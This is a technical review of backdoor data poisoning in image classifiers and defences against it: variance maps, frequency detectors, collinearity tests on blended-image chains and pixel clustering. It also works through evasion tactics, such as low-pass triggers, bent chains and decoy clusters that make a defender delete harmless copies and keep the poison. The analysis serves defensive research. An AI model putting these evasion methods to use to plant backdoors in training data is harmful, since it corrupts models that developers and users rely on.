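With one poisoned class on CIFAR-10, the variance-based defence and SCAn perform about equally well, averaging 96.3 and 96.1, and SCAn's results varied by about two points between repetitions. This is impressive for the variance-based defence because, unlike SCAn, it needs no clean data. When every class is poisoned, SCAn's score drops sharply, and AGPD does better than the variance-based defence unless the trigger is strong. Over all 80 configurations, including those with opaque stickers, the variance-based defence averages 78.7, AGPD 70.8, ABL 62.5 and SCAn 55.4. That ranking depends a good deal on how many of the configurations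 poison every class.

The Tiny ImageNet scores for one poisoned class are less impressive than they look, because poisons make up about 95% of the target class. The attack relabels 10% of the dataset, or 10,000 images, to a class that normally has 500. A defender could find that class by counting its images, and discarding all of it would give an F1 of about 98, as good as the best score in the table for that setting. On CIFAR-10, where about half of the target class is poisoned, discarding the class would give an F1 of only about 69.

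Poisoning every class lowers the poisoned share of each class to about 10%, or 50 images per class on Tiny ImageNet. Aseervatham and colleagues reserve only a fifth of the training data for extracting the pattern, which leaves about ten poisoned images per class. If the 20 suspects come from that fifth, at least half of them must be clean. For the example pixel at α = 0.5, the variance would then fall by about 10% instead of 75%. This could explain much of the failure, though the weak network also has to learn 200 triggers at once.

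Of the experiments, the attack on every class therefore comes closest to a low poisoning rate. A single-target attack that poisons 1% of CIFAR-10 would poison a similar share of the target class, but the variance-based defence has no results at that rate. Yang and colleagues tested competing defences on blended triggers at 1%, with 30 clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, SCAn found 96.4% of the poisons and AGPD found 97.8%, both with false positive rates that rounded to zero at two decimal places. On Tiny ImageNet, SCAn found 96.7% and AGPD found none.

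### Why a whole-image blend is the hard case

Four of the six triggers cover nine pixel positions, less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. A map of low variance can reveal a trigger this small because the variance at those positions contrasts clearly with the rest of the image, but a trigger blended evenly over the whole image creates no such contrast.

Before using the variance map, Aseervatham and colleagues rescale it so that the lowest variance becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

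scaled variance = (variance − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A whole-image blend multiplies every pixel's variance by the same factor, (1 − α)², which cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the scaled map. Apart from sampling error, the scaled map therefore matches the one the unblended pictures would give, and the mask selects places where those pictures vary little, such as a plain background. The gradient map may still show influential pixels, but the variance map gives no information about the trigger.

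The larger kitten is the only trigger close to this case, though its transparent background may leave some pixels unchanged. As an opaque sticker it was easy to detect, with F1 scores of 99.9 on CIFAR-10 and 100.0 on Tiny ImageNet. For blended triggers, Aseervatham and colleagues report only the average over all six. The CIFAR-10 average at α = 0.5 implies a score of at least 92 for the larger kitten, even if the other five triggers were detected perfectly. At α = 0.1 the same calculation gives a minimum of only 60, and on Tiny ImageNet it gives no minimum above 0. AGPD scored 0 on the opaque version on Tiny ImageNet, so a detector that works on small triggers can fail on a large one.

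The experiments and the training of the stage 5 detectors also included no blend ratios below 0.1, so neither covers the Hello Kitty attack at α = 0.02, which worked well in face recognition. Every configuration contained poison, so the experiments don't show how many images the defence would flag in a clean dataset.

The assumption of a static trigger is more fundamental. If the pattern moves or differs between images, no pixel has low variance across the suspects. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that clustering the suspects by variance might handle a trigger with a few possible positions, but they have not tested this. Other defences have similar difficulty. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that many classical tools for cleaning datasets work against reusable patches but struggle with sample-specific triggers.

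### Pictures as sums of waves

A frequency test avoids comparing images with one another. It asks whether a single picture has more fine detail than a photograph should.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. For one colour channel of an N by N picture with pixel values g(x, y), the strength of each wave is

D(j, k) = w(j) · w(k) · Σₓ Σᵧ g(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)j / N] · cos[π(y + ½)k / N]

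where j and k run from 0 to N − 1 and the w terms are fixed scaling constants. The numbers j and k count how many half-waves fit across and down the picture. D(0, 0) is proportional to the average brightness, and the highest values of j and k describe patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel.

For example, if a row of four pixels has the values 60, 100, 140 and 180, the slowest wave has a strength of 126 before scaling, and the fastest has a strength of 9. Rearranging the values as 60, 180, 100 and 140 changes those strengths to 43 and 105. The mean and variance stay the same, but most of the variation is now in faster waves.

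The transform can be reversed exactly, so it loses no information. It is useful because photographs have a typical spectrum. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, cite classic studies that found that average strength falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the frequency. They averaged the spectra of pictures with each of eight kinds of trigger, and all eight averages had more high-frequency content than is typical of photographs.

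A small sticker has sharp edges, so its excess is easy to understand. For blended triggers, Zeng and colleagues suggest that combining two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels differ more. The mathematics supports this only for some triggers. The DCT is linear, so the spectrum of a blend is the same weighted average as its pixels:

D(poisoned image) = (1 − α) · D(image) + α · D(trigger)

Call the squared strength of a wave its power, and let R be the trigger's power at some frequency divided by the average power of photographs there. If the photographs' own strengths average out to zero at that frequency, blending multiplies the average power by

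(1 − α)² + α² · R

This exceeds 1 only if R is greater than (2 − α)/α. At α = 0.2 the trigger needs more than nine times the power of a typical photograph at the same frequency, and at α = 0.02 it needs more than 99 times. At high frequencies, where photographs have very little power, a cartoon with hard outlines may reach such values, and random noise often will. If the trigger is itself an ordinary photograph, R is about 1, and blending at α = 0.2 reduces the power at every frequency by about a third without changing the relative power of different frequencies.

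A detector that looks for excess fine detail should therefore be poor at detecting mixtures of two photographs, including chains of blends. A trained network might still use other signs, such as low contrast or clipped brightness values. Zeng and colleagues included random mixtures of dataset images in their training data. Their network reached 98.6% accuracy on that training data overall, so it probably learned to recognise many of the mixtures, but they did not test mixtures of photographs separately.

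### Detecting one image at a time

To build their detector, Zeng and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish clean pictures from damaged copies, using the DCT of each image. They damaged the copies by adding white or coloured blocks, Gaussian noise, shadows, or a faint second picture from the same dataset. None of the triggers used for testing appeared in the training data. Even so, their claim that the detector needs no prior knowledge of the attack is a little generous, because the types of damage closely resemble the known attacks.

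The detector needs a trusted sample of clean pictures similar to those under inspection. It doesn't need class labels, a trained classifier or more than one poisoned image, so it can be used on a scraped, unlabelled collection.

These are the results for the Hello Kitty blend. Half of each test set was poisoned, so the reported accuracy and recall determine the false positive rate. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, TSRD contains Chinese traffic signs, and PubFig contains faces at a higher resolution.

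| Detector trained on | Tested on | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 99.4% | 12.1% |
| PubFig | PubFig | 100% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 96.2% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adapted to GTSRB | GTSRB | 45.7% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adapted to TSRD | TSRD | 92.0% | 24.8% |

The frequency representation helped detection. On CIFAR-10, a comparison detector given ordinary pixels found only 30.9% of the blended images. Blends were easier to detect in larger images, and a simple linear detector was enough for those more than 160 pixels wide.

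The headline detection rate is 98.5%, averaged over all triggers, but false positives are a bigger problem than this figure suggests. At a poisoning rate of 1%, precision would be about 30% for the CIFAR-10 detector and 8% for the GTSRB detector. The CIFAR-10 detector was almost useless on German traffic signs because it flagged most of the clean ones. Adapting it with 100 clean signs and 100 damaged copies reduced the false positives but halved recall for blended triggers. There was no similar drop for the other triggers. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the two datasets, and note that adaptation worked better on Chinese signs.

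This is a serious limitation for data scraped from the web, which mixes sharp photographs with drawings, screenshots and heavily compressed files. Many clean images in such data would differ from the detector's training images in the frequencies it examines.

### Triggers without fine detail

Zeng and colleagues also designed a smooth trigger to evade their own detector. It is a pattern with its high frequencies filtered out, chosen so that it still works as a backdoor. Blurring ordinary triggers was not good enough, because the resulting attacks succeeded only 75.5% of the time on average and reduced accuracy on clean images to 76.3%.

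They start instead with an empty pattern and a classifier already trained on similar data. For each picture that does not yet receive the target label, they calculate which small change would push the classifier towards that label, remove the high frequencies from the change, and add the rest to the pattern. They repeat this until the pattern misleads the classifier often enough. They use the wrong label that the pattern produces most often as the target.

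With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the smooth trigger worked on 97.3% of test pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures was 84.5%, compared with 85.5% without poison. On GTSRB, the attack success rate was 97.9%, and the frequency detector found only 55.3% of the triggered pictures. However, the attacker needs more access than in the original blended attack, which assumed no access to a model or to the training images.

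A smooth trigger would also be harder to detect with the principal components described in the previous section, because photographs vary most in their low frequencies. Using both tests would therefore still leave smooth triggers hard to detect.

Retraining the detector on the smooth trigger restored much of its performance. On GTSRB, recall rose to 85.5%, and removing the flagged pictures before training cut the attack success rate to 13.0%. On CIFAR-10, the retrained detector also found 89.4% of pictures with other low-pass triggers it had not seen. Retraining on a merely blurred pattern did not generalise as well. A defender therefore has to include a strong smooth trigger in the detector's training data, and a new way of optimising triggers could make the detector less effective again.

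Later attacks are designed to make the trigger harder to detect. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches for a few frequency bands to alter and penalises changes noticeable in the pixels or the spectrum. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) blends only selected frequencies. It uses a preliminary model to find the parts of a target-class picture that matter most for its classification, keeps the frequencies that those parts share with the full picture, and moves the same frequencies of other pictures towards the kept values. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded 89.3% of the time, with a typical pixel change of about four brightness levels out of 255 (calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratio).

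*Checkerboard* (2026) adds a pattern that alternates at every pixel, which strong smoothing can suppress. A lower-frequency variant that alternates every two pixels withstands smoothing much better, but it is less separated from ordinary images than the original and needs moderately more poisoned samples at the same strength.

Recent defences against frequency triggers tend to add a trained model. *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) reports finding 99.8% of poisons from FTrojan, an attack that alters DCT coefficients, with 4.3% false positives. For FIBA, which inserts the central frequencies of another picture, it reports finding 91.2% of poisons with 7.3% false positives. Yang and colleagues found that SCAn, which does not examine image frequencies, caught at least 99.8% of FTrojan poisons on all three datasets at a 5% poisoning rate, with no false positives. A trigger designed around image frequencies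 may therefore be easy to detect in a network's activations.

*Lite-BD* (2026) uses frequencies only after a model is deployed. If simpler image transformations have not disrupted the trigger, it filters the suspicious image one frequency band at a time and checks whether the model's prediction returns to the original label. If filtering a band restores that label, the band is likely to contain the trigger. The method protects the deployed model but does not clean the training data.

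### Comparing an image with its denoised copy

Another method, *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023), uses denoising to look for unwanted detail. It first trains a network on the suspect data, then makes two denoised copies of every image, one with a median filter and one by averaging similar regions. It adds up how far the network's output changes for each copy and removes the images with the largest totals. Zhao and Lao could not separate poisoned from clean images by measuring how much denoising changed the pixels, so the method relies on the network to amplify the differences.

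They tested two blended triggers on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.2. The method found 97.4% of the images poisoned with the Hello Kitty trigger and 99.8% of those with a random pattern, and attack success after retraining fell to 3.1% and 0.2%, respectively. To achieve this, they discarded 30% of the training set, or 15,000 images. Even if a tenth of the dataset had been poisoned, two thirds of the discarded images would have been clean. Accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points for these triggers.

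Zhao and Lao compare these figures with a recall of 96.3% for the frequency detector. They give this number for both triggers, and it is exactly what Zeng and colleagues reported for Hello Kitty, so they probably copied it instead of measuring it again. Zeng and colleagues also reported a false positive rate of 2.3%, which means the frequency detector wrongly flags far fewer clean images on that dataset.

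Smoother triggers are also harder for this method to detect. One attack adds a faint sine wave to traffic signs that already belong to the target class. When Zhao and Lao removed 30% of the whole training set, they caught 39.9% of the poisoned images. Random deletion would have caught about 30%. The attack's success rate still fell from 51.5% to 1.9%, but accuracy on clean signs fell from 95.5% to 88.5%.

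## Testing whether images lie on a line between two others

The variance and frequency tests detect almost nothing in a chain of blended images, but a defender can check directly whether the images lie on a line between two others. The attack that produces such a chain exploits semi-supervised learning, in which a network is trained partly on its own predictions.

### How a guessed label spreads

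In semi-supervised learning, the developer labels a few images and collects many more without labels. The network predicts labels for the unlabelled images, and the algorithm trains it on those predictions as if they were correct. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) reports that one such algorithm, FixMatch, reaches 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 40 labelled images. FixMatch accepts a prediction only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, then trains the network to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy of the image. Two related algorithms, UDA and MixMatch, differ mainly in how they turn predictions into labels.

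Carlini starts the chain at a labelled picture of the target class (α = 0) and ends it at the picture the attacker wants misclassified (α = 1). The network soon learns the label of the first picture. The next mixture looks nearly the same, so the network gives it the same label, and once the network is confident enough, the algorithm trains on that guess. This raises the network's confidence in the following mixture. In one FixMatch run, the network had learned the first picture after about ten epochs (passes through the data), and the label reached the far end of the chain at epoch 80.

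The attack's success depends on how the mixtures are spaced along the line. Carlini compared eleven spacings with 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images) poisoned. A spacing that left few mixtures near the far end failed in all eight trials, and the label typically stopped spreading around α = 0.9. The best spacing, which placed mixtures three times as densely at the start as at the end, succeeded in seven of eight. Dividing the same number of images among several lines was always worse than using one. An efficient attacker therefore puts all the poisons on a single line, which helps the defender.

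These are the main results, as successes out of eight trials. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger pictures, each 96 by 96 pixels.

| Dataset | Method | 0.1% poisoned | 0.2% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| | UDA | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| | FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | UDA | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| | FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 8 |
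| STL-10 | MixMatch | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| | FixMatch | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The average success rate is 67% at 0.1% poisoning and 91% at 0.5%. Each cell is based on only eight trials, so seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. A larger experiment with 1,600 pairs of pictures had a 51% success rate, but Carlini had halved the unlabelled data and cut the number of epochs to a quarter to save time. In that experiment, success ranged from 25% when the target class was "horse" to 85% for "bird" or "cat", and he could not explain why some pictures were easier to attack.

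The attack works best on the most accurate training methods. It rarely succeeded against older ones that reached only about 60% accuracy, and deliberately weakening the newer ones made them less vulnerable too. In 2021, Carlini predicted, based on methods published in 2019 and 2020, that better training methods would probably make the problem worse.

An attacker who doesn't know any labelled image can start from an unlabelled one, but the network may then become confident about a mixture in the middle first. The label it gives that mixture spreads in both directions and is often wrong for both end images. Adding chains that link the starting image to others made the intended label more likely, and this version succeeded in 24 of 48 trials with 1% of the data poisoned.

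### Later experiments

The closest thing to an independent replication appears to be a negative result from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who tried to use the chain to plant a true backdoor. They took ten unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures of the target class and connected each to a copy of itself with a strong trigger added, using ten mixtures per chain. The attack success rate was not high. They suspect that the network gave all the mixtures the target label, but that many contained too little of the trigger for it to learn anything from them. If so, the labelling worked as the attacker wanted, and the failure doesn't count against Carlini's result, which concerned a single picture. The experiment also supports his result only weakly, because every chain began and ended with a picture of the target class.

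Their successful attack adds a repetitive grid to pictures of the target class, without using a chain, and relies on the network to label them correctly. Its success rate was above 80% in most settings with 0.2% of the data poisoned. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) also treats predicted labels as the weak point, and reports that simple attacks are highly effective if they influence the labels predicted for the poisoned images.

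*Phantom* (Knauer, Rieger and colleagues, 2024) uses blending to lower a model's overall accuracy. The attack relies on the network overfitting its few labelled pictures enough to recognise even a faint copy of one, as the researchers expect it to. For each poison, they crop two pictures that they guess are in the labelled set, place the crops side by side, and blend the result into an ordinary picture. At α = 0.1, with 5% of the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images poisoned, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 83.7% and UDA's from 79.6% to 68.7%. These results support the idea that pixel-wise mixtures can corrupt guessed labels, although the poisons do not form a chain.

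Later defences have concentrated on triggers. In *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024) disturb selected frequencies in the unlabelled images to break the link between a repeated pattern and a class, and report that attack success falls from 99.78% to 0%. This is a different problem from finding fifty images that lie on a line.

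### From the blending formula to a test

Take three images from the chain with blend ratios a < b < c. The middle image is itself a mixture of the outer two:

image at b = (1 − t) · image at a + t · image at c, where t = (b − a) / (c − a)

Any three images on the chain are therefore collinear, and a defender can detect this without having either of the original parent images. Carlini calls the chain "trivially detectable" for this reason and reports that trial-and-error sampling found the poisons in under ten minutes on a GPU. He gives no tolerance, number of trials or false positive rate. The algorithm and calculations below are a reconstruction from the blending formula, not his results.

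Stored images are not perfectly collinear, because computers round pixel values to whole numbers. A rounding error is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so its average square is 1/12. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the errors together have a length of

√(3,072 / 12) = 16 grey levels

This is the expected distance of a stored mixture from the line between its two parents, and it varies by only about 0.13 from one image to the next. If all three images are mixtures, all three have rounding errors, and the distance is between 20 and 23.

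Unrelated images are much further from being collinear. With the standard deviation of 64 per pixel used in earlier examples, two of them are typically about 5,000 grey levels apart, and a third lies about 4,300 from the line through them. The gap between 23 and 4,300 leaves plenty of room for a threshold:

1. Draw three images at random. Call the two that are furthest apart u and w, and the third v.
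2. Find the point on the line nearest to v, at t = (v − u) · (w − u) / |w − u|².
3. Compute the residual, |v − u − t(w − u)|.
4. Keep the line if the residual is at most 25 and v is at least 250 from both u and w.
5. Collect every image in the dataset within 25 of the segment or just beyond its ends. Redraw the line through the outermost ones and repeat until no more images join.

The minimum separation in step 4 excludes near-duplicates, which occur in CIFAR-10. If v is almost a copy of u, it lies close to every line through u. For evenly spaced mixtures, the rule also discards about a quarter of the chain's triples.

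The tolerance must be larger if someone has altered the files. An error of e grey levels per pixel adds about 55e to an image's distance from the line, so recompression with a typical error of 4 would add over 200. A defender could raise the tolerance to several hundred (and the minimum separation with it) and remain well below 4,300. Resizing every image in the same way is mostly harmless because, apart from rounding, a resized mixture is the same mixture of the resized parents.

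An attacker could add noise on purpose. Carlini tried this for another reason, to stop neighbouring mixtures from rounding to identical images. Small amounts did not improve the attack and larger amounts made it worse, though he does not say by how much.

### What the search costs

A chain of 50 images contains 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 collinear triples. A dataset of 50,000 images contains about 2 × 10¹³ triples in all, so finding one of these collinear triples by random sampling takes about 1.06 billion trials on average.

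Each trial reads three images of 3,072 bytes, so a billion trials read about 10 trillion bytes. A GPU that reads, say, 500 billion bytes per second would finish them in about 20 seconds and would find about thirty hits in ten minutes, on average. Carlini's reported time is therefore plausible. One hit is enough, because step 5 finds the rest of the chain by checking each image once.

The number of trials per hit is roughly the cube of the dataset size divided by the chain length:

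trials per hit ≈ (n / m)³

It depends on the poisoning rate and hardly at all on the size of the dataset:

| Poisoning rate | Trials per hit |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | 1 trillion |

At 0.01%, random sampling would take hours at the same speed. A better search would start with images that are unusually close together. On a chain 5,000 grey levels long with 50 images, neighbours are about 100 grey levels apart on average, so testing each image with its nearest neighbours would be enough.

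False hits are a bigger constraint than speed. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only one triple in a billion is a real hit, so a test that wrongly passed one clean triple in a million would produce about a thousand false hits for each real one. Step 5 guards against these because an accidental line should contain only three images, while a chain contains dozens.

The attacker can also try to evade the test by bending the chain. If the path bulges sideways by 1,000 grey levels at its midpoint, most triples would fail the test. However, any three consecutive images in a chain of fifty would still lie within about 2 grey levels of a straight line, so a search among neighbours with a smaller minimum separation could find them. Carlini notes that the test cannot detect a chain made with an image generator, because its path through pixel space need not be straight.

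An attacker can also evade the test with a very short chain. If the developer starts from a network whose weights the attacker knows, the attacker can find a slightly altered copy of the chosen picture that the network already assigns to the target class, and build the chain between the original and this copy. In Carlini's experiment this worked in eight of ten trials, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. If the two ends were only 100 grey levels apart, every triple would fail the separation rule. However, the defender would see fifty near-copies of one picture, which is itself suspicious.

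### Why fixed-trigger blends escape

Suppose an attacker blends a trigger t into pictures x₁, x₂ and so on, with the same α. Subtracting one poison from another gives

p₁ − p₂ = (1 − α)(x₁ − x₂)

and the trigger cancels out. The collinearity test uses only differences between images, so it cannot see the one component that the poisons share. Geometrically, blending shrinks the whole arrangement of pictures towards the trigger, as in a scale model. Three poisons are collinear only if the three originals were. At α = 0.2, a typical distance of 4,300 from the line falls to about 3,400, which is nowhere near a tolerance of 25.

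Each poison does lie on a line with its original and the trigger, so what the defender can find depends on which of these the dataset also contains:

| Also in the dataset | What the defender can find |
|---|---|
| Neither the originals nor the trigger | No line |
| The trigger | Two points on each line, which proves nothing |
| The originals | Parallel differences |
| The originals and the trigger | One collinear triple per poison |
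| The same original at several blend ratios | A short chain per original |

These cases are deduced from the formula and not backed by experiments. If the dataset contains the trigger and all the originals, 500 poisoned images give 500 collinear triples among 2 × 10¹³, about one-fortieth as many as a 50-image chain gives. But all 500 lines pass through the trigger, so after the first hit the defender can keep the trigger as one of the three images and search only for the other two, which takes about 2.5 million trials per hit.

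If only the originals are present, the equation above becomes useful. The difference between two poisons is parallel to the difference between their originals and shorter by the factor 1 − α. The four images form a trapezium whose other two sides, extended, meet at the trigger. A defender who had matched two poisons with their originals could read α off the ratio of the lengths and then recover the trigger:

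t = (p − (1 − α)x) / α

To match them, the defender would look for pairs of images that are unusually close. For a blank white trigger, a poison is about 1,660 grey levels from its original at α = 0.2 and about 170 at α = 0.02, compared with 5,000 between unrelated pictures. A fainter trigger therefore makes the pair easier to find, although it makes the poison harder to detect from means and variances. Dividing by α magnifies rounding errors, to about 14 grey levels per pixel at α = 0.02, but averaging over 500 pairs would reduce that to below 1.

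The difference between each poison and its original, p − x, equals α(t − x). Because x varies, these differences are generally not parallel. They become parallel if the attacker adds the trigger instead of averaging it in, as in the failed attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Each of that attack's ten sources would yield a line of ten images, and all ten lines would run in the direction of the trigger, except where pixel values hit 0 or 255. The 100 poisons would contain 1,200 collinear triples, compared with 161,700 in a single chain of 100 images.

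How often the original images remain in real datasets is an open question. Chen and colleagues' experiment did not include them, and Knauer and colleagues simulated their attack by replacing clean images with poisoned ones, which removed the originals. An attacker who uploads altered copies of public pictures cannot delete the originals, so a crawler may well collect both.

### Innocent lines

Some legitimate images are mixtures too. Mixup, a common training technique, averages random pairs of training images and their labels. Carlini lists it as a component of MixMatch, and *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), a defence against backdoors in semi-supervised learning, mixes labelled images with unlabelled ones to recover accuracy lost to its other steps. Training software normally creates these mixtures as it runs without saving them, so a defender inspecting the stored dataset will not see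 them.

If a dataset includes saved mixtures of two images, every mixture whose parents are also in the dataset forms a collinear triple with them. Suppose a dataset contains 50,000 originals, 5,000 saved mixtures of random pairs, and a poisoned chain of 50 images. The mixtures contribute about 5,000 collinear triples and the chain 19,600, so about a fifth of the triples would be harmless. The defender can usually distinguish mixtures from a chain by counting the images on the line, since a single mixture and its parents make only three. This is harder if someone has saved mixtures of the same pair at nine blend ratios, which puts eleven images on one line.

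Ordinary images can also lie on a line. Copies of a picture with different amounts of brightness added are collinear until pixels reach 0 or 255, and so are any three blank grey images. Video causes the most difficulty. When one still shot dissolves into another over one second at 25 frames per second, the video contains about 25 evenly spaced mixtures of the two pictures. These are blends in pixel space, so the defender would need to know where the frames came from to rule out an attack.

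## Clustering images by pixel distance

The images in a chain of blends are unusually close together, which is suspicious even if the chain is not straight. A clustering algorithm, which sorts data into groups of similar items, can detect this closeness without searching for lines.

The usual measure of closeness is Euclidean distance. For two CIFAR-10 pictures, each a list of 3,072 values, this is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding values. If one picture is a copy of another with every value raised by 10, the two are 10 × √3,072, or about 554 grey levels, apart. Two unrelated pictures in the running example are about 5,000 apart. The measure ignores what the pictures show, so a frog can be closer to a lorry on a similar background than to another frog.

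### Three kinds of algorithm

In k-means, the defender chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns every image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) note in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that k-means returns k groups even if the data has no natural groups.

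Agglomerative clustering starts with every image in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the closest remaining groups are further apart than a threshold. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) describes the sequence of merges as a tree, called a dendrogram, which the defender cuts at a chosen height.

Density-based clustering groups images that lie in crowded regions. In DBSCAN, the best-known version, the defender sets a radius and a minimum number of images. An image is a core image if at least that many images, including itself, lie within the radius. Core images within the radius of one another form a group, and any other image within the radius of a core image joins that group. The algorithm leaves the remaining images ungrouped as noise. DBSCAN suits the search for poison better than k-means because most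 clean photographs have no very close neighbours and can stay ungrouped.

### A chain depends on the linkage rule

Agglomerative clustering also needs a linkage rule, which defines the distance between two groups. The choice of rule matters a great deal for a chain of images but hardly at all for compact groups that are far apart.

Take 50 evenly spaced blends of two pictures that are 5,000 grey levels apart. With steps of about 102, the chain is a dense thread, but from end to end it is as long as the distance between two unrelated pictures. These are the thresholds needed to keep all 50 images in one group:

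| Linkage rule | Distance between two groups | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Closest pair of images | about 100 |
| Average | Mean over all pairs | about 2,500 |
| Complete | Furthest pair of images | about 5,000 |

Single linkage with a threshold of 150 joins the whole chain into one cluster while most photographs stay separate. At a threshold of 1,000, complete linkage would split the chain into at least five clusters of at most ten images each. A threshold high enough for complete linkage to join the whole chain would also merge large parts of the clean data.

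Real chains are less regular. Carlini's best spacing is three times as dense at the start as at the end, so the average step grows from about 67 to about 200. He describes sampling the blend ratios from a probability distribution. If he drew them at random, the largest gap in a chain of 50 would typically be between 400 and 500, and single linkage with a threshold of 150 would split the chain into several pieces. Removing a sizeable piece would probably stop the attack, because the guessed label has to spread along the whole chain.

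DBSCAN has a similar weakness where images are sparse. With a radius of 250 and a minimum of five images, an image in the middle of the evenly spaced chain qualifies as a core image, because it and its two neighbours on each side make five. Where the steps are 200, an image has only one neighbour on each side within the radius, so it does not qualify.

Bending the chain does little to stop single linkage from detecting it. A sideways bulge of 1,000 grey levels, which would make most of the random triples fail the collinearity test, lengthens the path by only about a tenth, raising the average step from 102 to 113.

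The memory needed for the search grows with the square of the number of images. Fifty thousand images form 1.25 billion pairs, and storing their distances at four bytes each takes about 5 gigabytes. A million images would need about 2 terabytes. A defender might save memory by clustering a random tenth of the data, but only about five of the 50 blends would remain. These would be roughly 1,000 grey levels apart, so the thread would no longer be dense.

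### Removing the largest cluster

Carlini reports that a standard implementation of agglomerative clustering on pixel distances identified the poisoned images in his attacks, and that removing the largest cluster prevented the attack completely. This is the most direct evidence that clustering raw pixels can find blended poison, and it is consistent with the geometry of blended images.

He does not report the linkage rule, the threshold, the number of images removed or the false positive rate. The linkage rule can't be inferred from the outcome, because even complete linkage might leave a ten-image piece of the chain as the largest cluster, and removing that piece could break the chain.

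The missing false positive rate is important because the rule deletes images from every dataset, including clean ones, which also have a largest cluster. In a clean dataset, that cluster might be a handful of duplicates if the threshold is very low. As the threshold rises, single linkage connects photographs through chains of intermediate ones, until the largest cluster contains most of the dataset. A defender who applies the rule without inspecting the cluster can't tell whether an attack took place.

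Even clustering a trained network's activations can raise false alarms on clean data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports five runs of this method on 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. It flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another, and none in the other three.

An attacker who knows the rule could also exploit it by adding 60 slightly altered copies of one harmless picture. These would form a larger cluster than the 50 blends, so the defender would delete the copies and keep the poison. Nobody appears to have tested this decoy, but the attacker would only need to supply slightly more than another 0.1% of the dataset.

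In experiments by Biggio and colleagues, a few well-placed points disrupted single linkage by forming bridges between existing clusters. After each addition, the algorithm was allowed to choose the cut that best preserved the original grouping, which favours the defender. When the attacker controlled 1% of a set of handwritten digits, the bridges scattered the worst-affected cluster over about 34 groups. The same number of randomly placed points had no such effect. *A Grid Based Adversarial Clustering Algorithm* (2018) notes that later work also studied poisoning attacks on complete linkage, so changing the linkage rule doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

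Carlini compares his chain to these bridges. Single linkage is good at finding his chain because it is sensitive to intermediate points, but such points can also easily cause it to cluster images incorrectly.

### Why fixed-trigger blends rarely form a cluster

Blending one trigger into many pictures only multiplies the distance between any two poisons by 1 − α, because the trigger cancels out of their difference. This is a reduction of 20% at α = 0.2, and it does not produce a thread. The table gives typical root-mean-square distances for the earlier example of a blank white trigger, assuming the blended pictures resemble the target class. Two clean pictures are about 5,020 apart.

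| α | Between two poisons | Between a poison and a clean picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,920 | 4,970 |
| 0.2 | 4,010 | 4,780 |
| 0.5 | 2,510 | 5,450 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 6,990 |

At α = 0.5 and above, the poisoned images form a recognisable group. At α = 0.2, they are only somewhat closer to one another than to clean images, and at α = 0.02 the difference is negligible.

If images were white noise, a 20% difference in distance would be large, because the distance between two random lists of 3,072 independent values varies by only about 1.3%. A distance of 4,010 would be extraordinary. Distances between photographs vary more because about 72% of the variance lies in 16 directions, as Prach and Lampert found for CIFAR-10. If those 16 directions share it equally and the values are normally distributed, the distance between two clean pictures varies by about 13%, and about one pair in twenty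 is closer than 4,010. In a class of 5,000 clean pictures, the average picture would then have about 250 clean neighbours within that distance. The real variance is less evenly spread, which makes distances vary even more.

A threshold low enough to keep those clean pictures apart would therefore keep most of the poisons apart too. The shrinkage is a property of the whole group of poisons, so nobody could measure it until clustering had found the group.

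k-means has a different problem. It looks for the split that most reduces the total squared distance from the images to their centres, and photographs offer better splits than the one between clean and poisoned. We can compare them using the average pixel variance as the unit, as in the discussion of principal components. For 500 white-trigger blends among 5,000 clean pictures at α = 0.2, separating the two groups removes about 45 units of variance. Splitting the class into light and dark halves removes about 64% of the variance in brightness, if brightness is normally distributed. In the earlier illustration, brightness held 768 units, so this split removes about 490. Even an average one of the 16 largest components, with 138 units, allows a split that removes 88.

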